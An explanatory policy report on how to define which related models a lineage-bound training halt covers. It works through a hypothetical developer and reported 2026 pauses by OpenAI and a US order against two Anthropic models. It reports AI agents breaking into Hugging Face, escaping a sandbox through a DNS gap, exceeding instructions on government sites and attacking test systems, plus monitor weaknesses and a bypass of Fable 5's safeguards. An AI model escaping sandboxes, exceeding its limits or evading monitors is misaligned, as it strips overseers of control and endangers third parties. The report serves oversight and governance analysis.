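# Defining a model lineage for a halt on one developer's AI training

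## What a halt on one developer's models covers, and how models descend from one another

A lineage-bound halt requires a developer to stop training one AI model and its close relatives. It starts when the model reaches a trigger, a measured level of capability that the developer or a government has marked in advance as too dangerous to train beyond without new safeguards. The halt doesn't apply to the developer's other models or to its competitors. Nobody has settled how closely related a model must be for the halt to cover it, and the halt's effectiveness depends on the answer.

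A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over a long computation on general data, mostly text and code, until the model predicts that data well. The result is a base model. The developer then shapes the base model in post-training, using worked examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

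The law has no such settled vocabulary. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, and these often relied on the definition of a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, which specifies how the parameters connect. This definition is sensible for deciding who is responsible for a chatbot, but it is much too narrow for a halt because every step of training changes the parameters. An order that named only M's final file would not cover even a saved copy that differs from it by a single update.

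### The trigger, and what stops when a model reaches it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines in detail what would trigger a halt. OpenAI tracks three areas of danger, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only the goal. A model meets one of the two tests for self-improvement if it brings about a generational improvement,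 such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, with certain scores chosen beforehand as warnings. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as having human experts try to draw the ability out. The group relies on judgement as well as scores, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, since better tools and prompting may later bring out more. The date of crossing therefore marks when people were persuaded that the model had the ability, and checkpoints from shortly before may already have had it.

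Twelve companies had published safety policies of this kind by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, finds capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. The policies differ on what would stop. The commitments by Meta and the Emirati company G42 cover further development of "the model". Microsoft would pause "development and deployment". OpenAI does not specify what would stop. Anthropic, in its policy at the time, promised not to train any model as capable as the one it could not yet secure, so the restriction depended on a model's capability rather than its descent.

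Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, a change that Williams and Freund examine in detail in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But halts on one developer's models do occur. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models.

A model's ancestry hardly matters in a worldwide halt on training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what governments would need to enforce one, mostly controls on chips: tracking where they go, gathering them in registered data centres, limiting the computation anyone may spend on training, and monitoring workloads. An inspector would need to know how large a training run is, but the limit would be the same whether the run began from random numbers or an existing checkpoint.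 The paper does treat post-training as something authorities may have to restrict separately, since a dangerous model may already exist. A halt on everything one company trains would be nearly as easy to describe, provided one could define what counts as part of the company.

A lineage-bound halt gives up this simplicity to be narrow. The best reason for narrowness is probably Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer stops while others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. A developer that shelves one family of models and keeps working on the rest loses less. But somebody must then classify every training run as related or unrelated to the halted family, and a developer that wants to go on training has a strong incentive to call its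 runs unrelated.

### What one model can pass to another

A model inherits most directly from another when it starts from a copy of its weights. Two models share weight ancestry when one started training from the other's weights, or when both started from the same weights. The simplest case is a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved earlier in its training. Post-training a copy changes its behavior and may add skills. Continued pretraining, another large run on general data, can add a great deal of knowledge. Engineers can also remove parts of a model's network (pruning) or average the weights of two models, usually ones trained from the same base (merging). A merged model has two parents, so a rule about descent has to specify how large a share must come from the triggering model for the merged model to count as its descendant.

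A model built from another model's weights inherits everything those weights encode, including abilities nobody has tested for, and later training overwrites it slowly. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared models with documented parents by their attention parameters, the weights that govern which earlier words a model draws on. NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and the curves for the two models are almost indistinguishable. Weights can even survive a change of architecture. Another model in the comparison, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, is a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on any one word, but its makers converted it from an ordinary "dense" model, Qwen-1.8B. A definition of lineage that required the same architecture would treat these two models as unrelated.

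Traces of a model's ancestry fade with repeated fine-tuning. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly fine-tuned two families of small image-recognition models. The similarity score fell with each round, though the signal lasted over several generations. The number of rounds mattered much more than whether the new images resembled the old ones. Large models trained on varied data usually keep more of what they had, but fading still limits what an outsider can detect. A developer's own training logs can show the descent exactly, however many rounds there have been.

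Distillation transfers behaviour from one model to another without copying weights. A developer collects outputs from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. The student may begin from random weights or from an unrelated company's base model. It learns what the teacher's outputs show, so a student trained on a model's chemistry answers may pick up little of its programming ability. Elon Musk's company xAI guards against outsiders distilling its models' reasoning traces, their written-out working, because distillation reproduces advanced capabilities quickly and with far less computation than the original took.

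The measured strength of a teacher model's signature depends on the test used. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its reasoning model R1 into small students that it built on the weights of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other teams then trained those students further. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that R1's signature, which lies in grammatical patterns in the answers, appeared on both probes in all twelve of the descendants studied, which came from two of the students. Seven of the twelve carried a stronger signature than their distilled parent on one probe, and three did on the other.

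*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It tested a prediction, made in advance, that small language models with a shared lineage would also share an arrangement in how they internally represent whether a statement is true. The prediction failed. Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by pruning a Llama 3.1 model and then distilling a larger teacher into it, scored 0.831. TinyLlama 1.1B, which has the same architecture and nearly the same size but was trained without a teacher, got the same score.

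Neither experiment measured a dangerous capability, so they can't establish whether a student of a triggering model is dangerous. They do suggest that a student can keep its teacher's style for generations while some of its internals resemble those of a model trained without a teacher. Similarity or dissimilarity between two models is therefore weak evidence of whether they are related.

Researchers define model lineage to suit the question they are studying. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a study of distillation, two models share an origin only if they go back to the same starting checkpoint and at least one of them is a further post-trained version of it. Under that definition, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B count as separate roots, or models with no parent, although one company released both under the same name. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 also counts as a root. In the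 work on R1's signature, that student instead descends from its Qwen base and has R1 as its teacher. Anyone who orders a halt has to decide how far back to trace a model's ancestry and whether a teacher counts as a parent.

A developer can also train a successor without reusing the earlier model's weights. This new-weights model starts from a random state, but if the developer uses the same data, code and reinforcement-learning tasks, it will probably end up with much the same abilities, because those abilities came from the data and tasks. It will not inherit anything peculiar to the earlier run, such as a quirk of its random start or a flaw that somebody introduced by editing the finished weights file. An outsider would struggle to prove this kind of descent because the evidence is in the developer's data stores and code.

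An earlier model can also shape a later one by helping to develop it. It may write training code, propose an architecture, invent practice tasks or choose which experiments to run, and the later model inherits those decisions, good and bad. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could commit sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

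The difficulty with this kind of inheritance is that it varies in degree. A model may have drafted a few test scripts, or it may have done the whole job, a level that Anthropic describes as the ability to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If a developer's engineers use a model every day, everything the developer trains afterwards will include some of that model's work.

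The engineers who built a model also know which mixtures of data worked, which training runs collapsed and what they would skip next time. None of this need be written down, and it can spare a new company many failed experiments. For a worldwide halt, Barnett and colleagues list measures such as protecting algorithmic secrets and even tracking where key researchers live and work, in case any of them joins a secret project. A halt on one developer has no equivalent, since other employers are training openly and hiring.

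### Alder, M and the eight relatives

We can compare rules using a single example with invented figures. An imaginary developer, Alder, pretrains a base model with 4×10²⁶ FLOP and adds 1×10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning to produce M, for a total of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. M crosses the trigger, so Alder must stop training M and its relatives. We must then decide whether the halt covers each of eight models.

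| No. | Relative | Training of its own (FLOP) | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Early checkpoint:** a copy of M saved before it crossed the trigger | none beyond M's | M's weights at an earlier moment |
| 2 | **Sibling:** another model from the same base model | its own post-training, size left open | the base model's weights |
| 3 | **Continued model:** M after continued pretraining | 2×10²⁶ | M's weights |
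| 4 | **Licensed copy:** M under licence to another firm, which fine-tunes it | 1×10²⁵ | M's weights |
| 5 | **Student:** a model trained on M's outputs | 2×10²⁵ | M's behaviour |
| 6 | **Successor:** Alder's next new-weights model | 6×10²⁶ | Alder's data and methods |
| 7 | **M-designed model:** a new-weights model that is largely M's design | left open | M's research |
| 8 | **Ex-staff model:** a new-weights model by former Alder staff at a new company | left open | know-how |

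Four-fifths of the computation behind M went into the base model, so if a halt froze M but released the base, Alder could make a second M with one reinforcement-learning run. The early checkpoint may be even closer to M. The licensed copy adds only 2% to M's computation, and training the student takes only 4% as much computation as M did, so a rule triggered by large new runs could miss both. The successor uses a fifth more computation than M did, but none of M's weights.

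The example specifies how each model was made but not how dangerous it is. The licensed copy may be used only to summarise contracts but still have M's abilities. The student may have learned little from M beyond how to talk to customers. Parties other than Alder hold the licensed copy and the ex-staff model, and the student could belong to anyone with access to M. An order addressed to Alder covers such models only if it applies to the models themselves, whoever holds them, and not just to the company.

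### Two errors

A definition of lineage can miss a dangerous related model or stop a harmless one. If the rule covers only models descended from M's weights, Alder can start training the successor from scratch the next day, with the same data and more computation, and will very likely have another model above the trigger when the run ends. If the rule covers everything M helped to make, it will stop the M-designed model, but also a small model for sorting support tickets, because M wrote part of the training code.

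OpenAI wants its capability tests to have "high precision and high recall", and both terms also apply to definitions of lineage. A definition's recall is the share of the dangerous relatives that it covers, and its precision is the share of the models it covers that are dangerous. Widening a definition tends to raise recall and lower precision.

Testing can show whether an existing relative of a dangerous model is also dangerous, up to the limits of the tests, but it can't assess a run that has yet to start, and a halt on training is largely about such runs. The halt therefore has to rely on a presumption based on descent. OpenAI already presumes that models derived from a safer one are usually safe enough. When it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores with coarser numbers) a model that it has found to be below High, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there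 is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. A lineage-bound halt does the reverse and treats the relatives of a dangerous model as dangerous until somebody shows otherwise. That presumption is very strong for the continued model and much weaker for the ex-staff model, where it depends on what the staff remember and how much computation they can buy.

Missing a dangerous relative looks like the graver error, since preventing it is the reason for having a halt. But stopping harmless models wastes money, and if the halt also blocks experimental training from the early checkpoint, safety researchers lose a way to study how M's dangerous ability arose. A broad definition may also discourage the developer from triggering the halt. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because the declaration would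 bring on very burdensome measures or even a pause. Each extra model that a definition covers adds to that burden, and under voluntary policies the developer itself makes the declaration. If Alder convinces itself that M has not crossed the threshold, the halt never begins for any of the eight models.

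## OpenAI's pauses on Astra training in August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI carried out something close to a lineage-bound halt. It was developing a model called Astra that appeared to have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it stopped part of its own training while its competitors continued. It had to specify what would stop, though it did not define in its statements that August which models were related to Astra. We can test its wording on Alder's models.

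### From the attack on Hugging Face to Astra's release

The first pause was a response to an attack in July, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment".

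OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted to secure the environments in which all the frontier models train, by isolating those environments better from the internet and from one another and by monitoring more of what the models did. It did not choose which training to pause by descent. If it had stopped only the models that carried out the attack and anything trained from their weights, the pause would probably not have covered Astra.

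On 7 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's cyber capabilities were Critical. It paused "internal activities involving Astra" that did not yet meet stricter controls, including restricted network access and encrypted model weights. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that the company had told the White House of the delay, and that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber risk.

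By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It first wanted to see from smaller training runs and evaluations how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many other Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure environments, and safety and alignment research would move first. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs and gave no date for them.

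OpenAI announced only on that day that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it wrote an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations.

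The large run had therefore already resumed when OpenAI announced the finding. The company never had to stop a major run in response to a confirmed crossing, and had instead paused earlier, when a crossing was only a possibility. This was more cautious, and it gave OpenAI time to build safeguards before it had to take a position on whether a model had crossed the threshold. It also means the pauses did not test the harder situation in which a developer has a confirmed Critical model, a large run in progress and no safeguards ready.

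### The September pause

The next escape came on 20 September. As the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an agent working on an information-retrieval task found a gap in its sandbox's filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a trained model with access to tools) for its latest models. ChatGPT and the service it sells to software developers kept running.

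News reports differ on the cause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the announcement came hours after OpenAI separately disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, which matches the escape through DNS. The government incidents may have affected the timing, but OpenAI's repairs were to the sandbox.

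OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause. It told the public about this on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI based its decision to resume on its own tests of its defences. Reuters also reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

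OpenAI said that it would not restart the run in which the agent escaped, although the reward scheme already penalised such escapes, and would begin a new one with more measures to align the model. In effect, it discarded that run's weights as tainted. But a reinforcement learning run starts from a pretrained model, and 北京商报 does not report where the new run would begin. If OpenAI went back to the same starting checkpoint, the new model is a sibling of the abandoned one and shares everything learned up to that point. Going back to that checkpoint would be enough if the agent picked up its habit of escaping during the abandoned run, but would help little if the habit was older.

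Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release. This decision was separate from the pause in training. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November with a cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol.

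### What the Preparedness Framework requires at Critical

At the Critical capability level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that limit the risk "during development, irrespective of deployment plans", so the requirement applies even if OpenAI keeps the model in-house. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

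The framework's weak point is its condition for ending a halt, which only requires OpenAI to have *specified* adequate safeguards and security controls. Read literally, this would let training resume on the basis of a written plan, before anyone had built or tested the safeguards. Building them doesn't guarantee that they will work, either. The agent got out of its training sandbox 23 days after the large run had restarted under the new requirements. The framework also requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which supports a stricter reading, because a plan can't reduce that risk until it is carried out.

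OpenAI followed the stricter reading in August, keeping Astra workloads on hold until they met the new standard and running smaller experiments before restarting the large run. Under commercial pressure, however, a company may do only what the narrowest reading of its rule requires. OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that it needed to go beyond its current framework, and promised to "evolve" the document to bring safeguards in training and deployment together. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out defences for each stage of a model's life, beginning with sandboxes during research. A halt rule would be stricter if it allowed training to resume only once those defences were working.

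Since the framework leaves open which models a halt covers, OpenAI had to settle that question workload by workload when Astra came under suspicion.

### The words that set the scope

OpenAI limited its measures by naming a model, setting a minimum capability level, specifying kinds of activity, and holding back one planned run.

The phrase "activities involving Astra" names only one model but covers a broad range of activities. It includes further training of Astra, and it also seems to include using Astra to write another model's training code or grade another model's answers. It leaves unclear when a modified copy stops being Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the release, refers to "Astra checkpoints", "Astra-based models" and "Astra and similar models". The first phrase covers saved copies, and the second presumably covers fine-tuned versions,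 whatever their names. The third has no clear limit, since a model can resemble Astra in its abilities, architecture or training data.

Even the plain name refers to more than one set of weights. The training data for the released model includes some collected as late as 6 August, the day before OpenAI's announcement, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The checkpoint that alarmed the testers that week was therefore probably not the one that customers received in September. This works in favour of a halt, because an order that uses the name would cover successive checkpoints instead of only one file. But the developer chooses the names, so Alder could train M's weights further and call the result something else.

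A capability floor would avoid that trick because it would cover every sufficiently capable model, related to Astra or not. From August, OpenAI required its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning, and for evaluations involving tools, on "models of Sol capability or higher", meaning GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. This floor governed monitoring and did not itself stop any training, but a halt could use the same wording. Because the floor is lower than the trigger, the halt would also cover models approaching the danger level.

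A floor set at "Sol capability" still needs a measurement, because the phrase could mean Sol's score on hacking tests or its general ability, and a model might be above Sol on one and below it on the other. The reference point also moves, because OpenAI reuses the name. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presented Sol as the flagship of three models, above Terra and Luna. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* covers newer versions of Sol and Luna under unchanged names. By November, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described GPT-6.2 Sol as OpenAI's "go-to model for everyday work", and OpenAI rated that model Critical for cyberattacks. Anyone who then read "Sol capability" as the capability of the current Sol would have raised the floor by a whole level, even though its wording had not changed. Tying the floor to a dated checkpoint or a fixed set of scores would prevent this drift.

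A wider scope also requires more computation. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the inference it monitored. For Astra, it extended monitoring to all inference with tools, including use outside training. The added computation gives a developer a reason to keep its floor high.

OpenAI singled out reinforcement learning, code execution, tool use and any work related to cyberattacks. This choice makes sense if the worry is that a model will escape during training, because a model in reinforcement learning takes actions, often with real tools, while a model in pretraining only predicts data. It makes less sense if the worry is that the model will become more capable, because Alder could give M its whole 2×10²⁶ FLOP of continued pretraining during a pause on reinforcement learning alone. The qualifier "intended for deployment" would also have let a developer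 keep training a powerful model that it meant to use only in its own research.

The table covers a hypothetical case in which Alder copies OpenAI's wording, applies it to M, and trains the student itself. The floor in this case is one level below the trigger, as GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was.

| Relative | Activities "involving M" | Models above a capability floor | Reinforcement learning and tool use |
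|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | covered | very likely covered | covered |
| Sibling | only if Alder counts it as a version of M | covered if it tests above the floor | covered |
| Continued model | covered | covered | missed during pretraining |
| Licensed copy | missed, as another firm holds it | missed | missed |
| Student | covers collecting M's outputs | covered if it tests above the floor | missed if it only imitates M's answers |
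| Successor | missed | covered once it passes the floor | covered after pretraining |
| M-designed model | covers M's design work | covered once it passes the floor | covered after pretraining |
| Ex-staff model | missed | missed | missed |

The fourth limit, a single planned run, covers at most one of the eight. OpenAI said the larger runs it held back were for "future versions of Astra", so they would have produced close relatives. A hold on one run is easy to understand and easy for the company to check, but a developer can easily get around it by dividing a large run into smaller ones. OpenAI openly continued smaller-scale training during its hold to gather evidence about safety, and an outsider could not easily distinguish that training from parts of a forbidden run.

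A capability floor is hardest to apply to the successor, which starts as random numbers with no capability and crosses the floor at some point during pretraining. Alder would have to test it repeatedly, and by the time a test shows it above the floor, Alder will already have used much of the computation. A rule based on the name never covers the successor, and a rule based on activity covers it only when reinforcement learning starts.

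Together, the tests cover all six relatives inside Alder at some stage, but neither of the two that belong to other firms. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI was managing its own research. The closest it came to binding anyone else was a plan to give its outside testers "recommended" security controls.

OpenAI could use broad and rather vague wording because workloads in scope usually just had to meet a security standard. A harmless workload covered by the wording could resume after moving to a secure environment, and nobody had to prove that it was unrelated to Astra. In a halt that forbids training outright, the same vagueness would cause far more problems, and Alder's engineers would have good reason to argue over whether each run was covered.

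### Whether the later models descend from GPT-6 Astra

In the summary of training content that it published for the European Union, OpenAI states that it did not make GPT-6 Astra by modifying or fine-tuning any "prior model". This is OpenAI's clearest public statement about Astra's ancestry. The natural reading is that Astra is a new-weights model with respect to GPT-5.6 and its predecessors, although OpenAI doesn't explain in the summary whether an unreleased base model would count as a "prior model".

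OpenAI also generated some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models had a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the terms of the Alder example, Astra is GPT-5.6's successor and to some extent its student, and it may also owe something to earlier models' help. A real model can therefore belong in several of the eight rows in the table of relatives at once.

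These relationships did not pass on every important behavior. OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and that Astra never did. Astra behaved better on this test even though it is better at hacking. A week after the release, OpenAI clarified that a model that shows no failures in such tests may still be unreliable in other settings. The result still counts against assuming that a model trained partly on another model's outputs will share that model's bad behavior.

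The summary's disclosures apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but it doesn't list those releases, which may include GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The data and training section of the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't help identify them either, because it describes reinforcement learning in general terms and names no base model.

The later Astras appear to share GPT-6 Astra's base model. GPT-6 Astra came from the largest training run in OpenAI's history, on more than 100,000 AI chips, and OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra ready to release within 25 days of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI is unlikely to have repeated that run for a minor version. The run it restarted on 28 August fits the simpler explanation that it kept applying reinforcement learning to weights it already had. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives that model a knowledge cutoff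 of 18 May 2026, and OpenAI's web crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended in about the same month. This is weak evidence, because two models trained separately on the same data would also have matching cutoffs.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 Sol descends from GPT-6 Astra. It shares a version number with GPT-6.2 Astra and a name with GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither is evidence of shared weights. "Sol" marks a position in OpenAI's product range, which the company changed when it put Astra above Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the two new models together, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are Critical for cyberattacks but only Astra is High for self-improvement. OpenAI could have produced models with these ratings by pruning Astra, distilling it into a smaller model, or pretraining a smaller model on the same data.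 A rule based on weight ancestry would cover a pruned model but not a separately pretrained one, and whether it covered a distilled model would depend on where that model's weights came from. A regulator who ordered OpenAI to stop training GPT-6 Astra and its descendants would need the company's training records to determine whether the order covered GPT-6.2 Sol, because the names, ratings and release dates would not be enough.

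## Government orders against one company's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order restricted access and not training, but the Department still had to specify what it covered, as anyone who orders a lineage-bound halt will have to, and it did so by naming the models. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has taken a much broader approach in its orders against companies that misused personal data. It identifies the misused data and requires the company to destroy every model made with it.

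### What the Commerce Department suspended

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

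On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. The letter, quoted in the Bloomberg report *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (carried in News Times, 2026), required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or any foreign person. US law also counts some releases of technology to foreigners inside the country as exports, so the order extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available, as it told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

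Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as new in controlling a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, and in treating remote use of the model as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Department had exceeded its authority.

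The quoted wording did not forbid training. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the acts that needed a licence: sending the model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. Anthropic's American staff could have kept training Mythos 5 throughout the suspension. The order may have slowed training indirectly by shutting out foreign colleagues. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

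The suspension ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, and let foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic use it. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards but remained unavailable, presumably because its users were the general public. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

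That repair changed a filter around the model, which addressed the government's concern about what users could get out of Fable 5. It would not justify lifting a halt on training, because a filter on users' requests does not limit the abilities that the next training run produces.

### How far a name reaches

OpenAI used the name Astra for several successive sets of weights. Anthropic instead sold one underlying model under two names, so the Department had to list both. If Lutnick had named only Fable 5, the product whose safeguards the Amazon researchers got around, the same model would have remained available as Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. After 26 June, a trusted partner could give its foreign staff the model under one name but not the other.

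The wording used for the targets also varied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes a passage of the first letter that identifies them as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", while the sentence that imposed the licence requirement refers to "the Mythos or Fable models". The letter of 26 June calls them the "Covered Models". None of these phrases mentions modified versions or models trained on the outputs of the two. The order could be read narrowly or loosely, but neither reading would have depended on whether a model was derived from the original two. A narrow reading would have missed a fine-tuned copy of Mythos 5 under a third name, and a loose one would have covered any later model that Anthropic called Fable, even one trained from scratch.

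A government can partly make up for this by amending the order. The kind of letter Lutnick used takes effect at once, with no public consultation. In his second letter he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope" of the controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. If Anthropic had started selling a lightly altered copy, he could have added that copy to the order within a day. Amendment works fairly well against evasion of limits on access, since a company can't sell a model to the public in secret, but it works poorly for limits on training, because officials may first hear of a training run after it has finished.

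Anthropic agreed to give the government access before release to any future models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Because this commitment depends on what a model can do, it would cover a new-weights model as readily as a fine-tuned one. But the access is tied to a model's release, and most of the training is over by then.

Capability also seems to explain why Anthropic could release Sonnet 5 on the morning of 30 June, the day the controls ended. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, attributes the government's lack of objection to Anthropic's finding that the model was much less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. Under a lineage-bound order, Anthropic would also have had to show that Sonnet 5 shared no weights with Mythos 5 and, under a broader definition, that it had not learned from Mythos 5's outputs.

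The main objection to naming models is that the government need not state why it chose these and not others. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what "principled distinctions, if any," his Department was drawing among advanced models, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic's later tests suggest that many did, at least for the behaviour in the Amazon report. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit. The government may have had unpublished evidence about Fable 5, but a developer still could not have told from the order whether its own next model would be treated the same way.

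One clear advantage of naming the models was that nobody had to debate what the order covered. A halt on "related models" would have begun with an argument about which models those were. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and removed both models within hours.

The legal dispute over access also bears on student models, which are trained on another model's answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the Department to defend its order by arguing that if users can train their own model on Fable 5's answers, giving them access comes close to handing over the technology. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules do not treat releasing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A court that accepted the Department's argument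 would be treating a student model as containing the technology of the model it was trained on. The Department withdrew the order a week after the customer sued, so a court may never rule on the argument.

### Orders to destroy whatever the data helped to make

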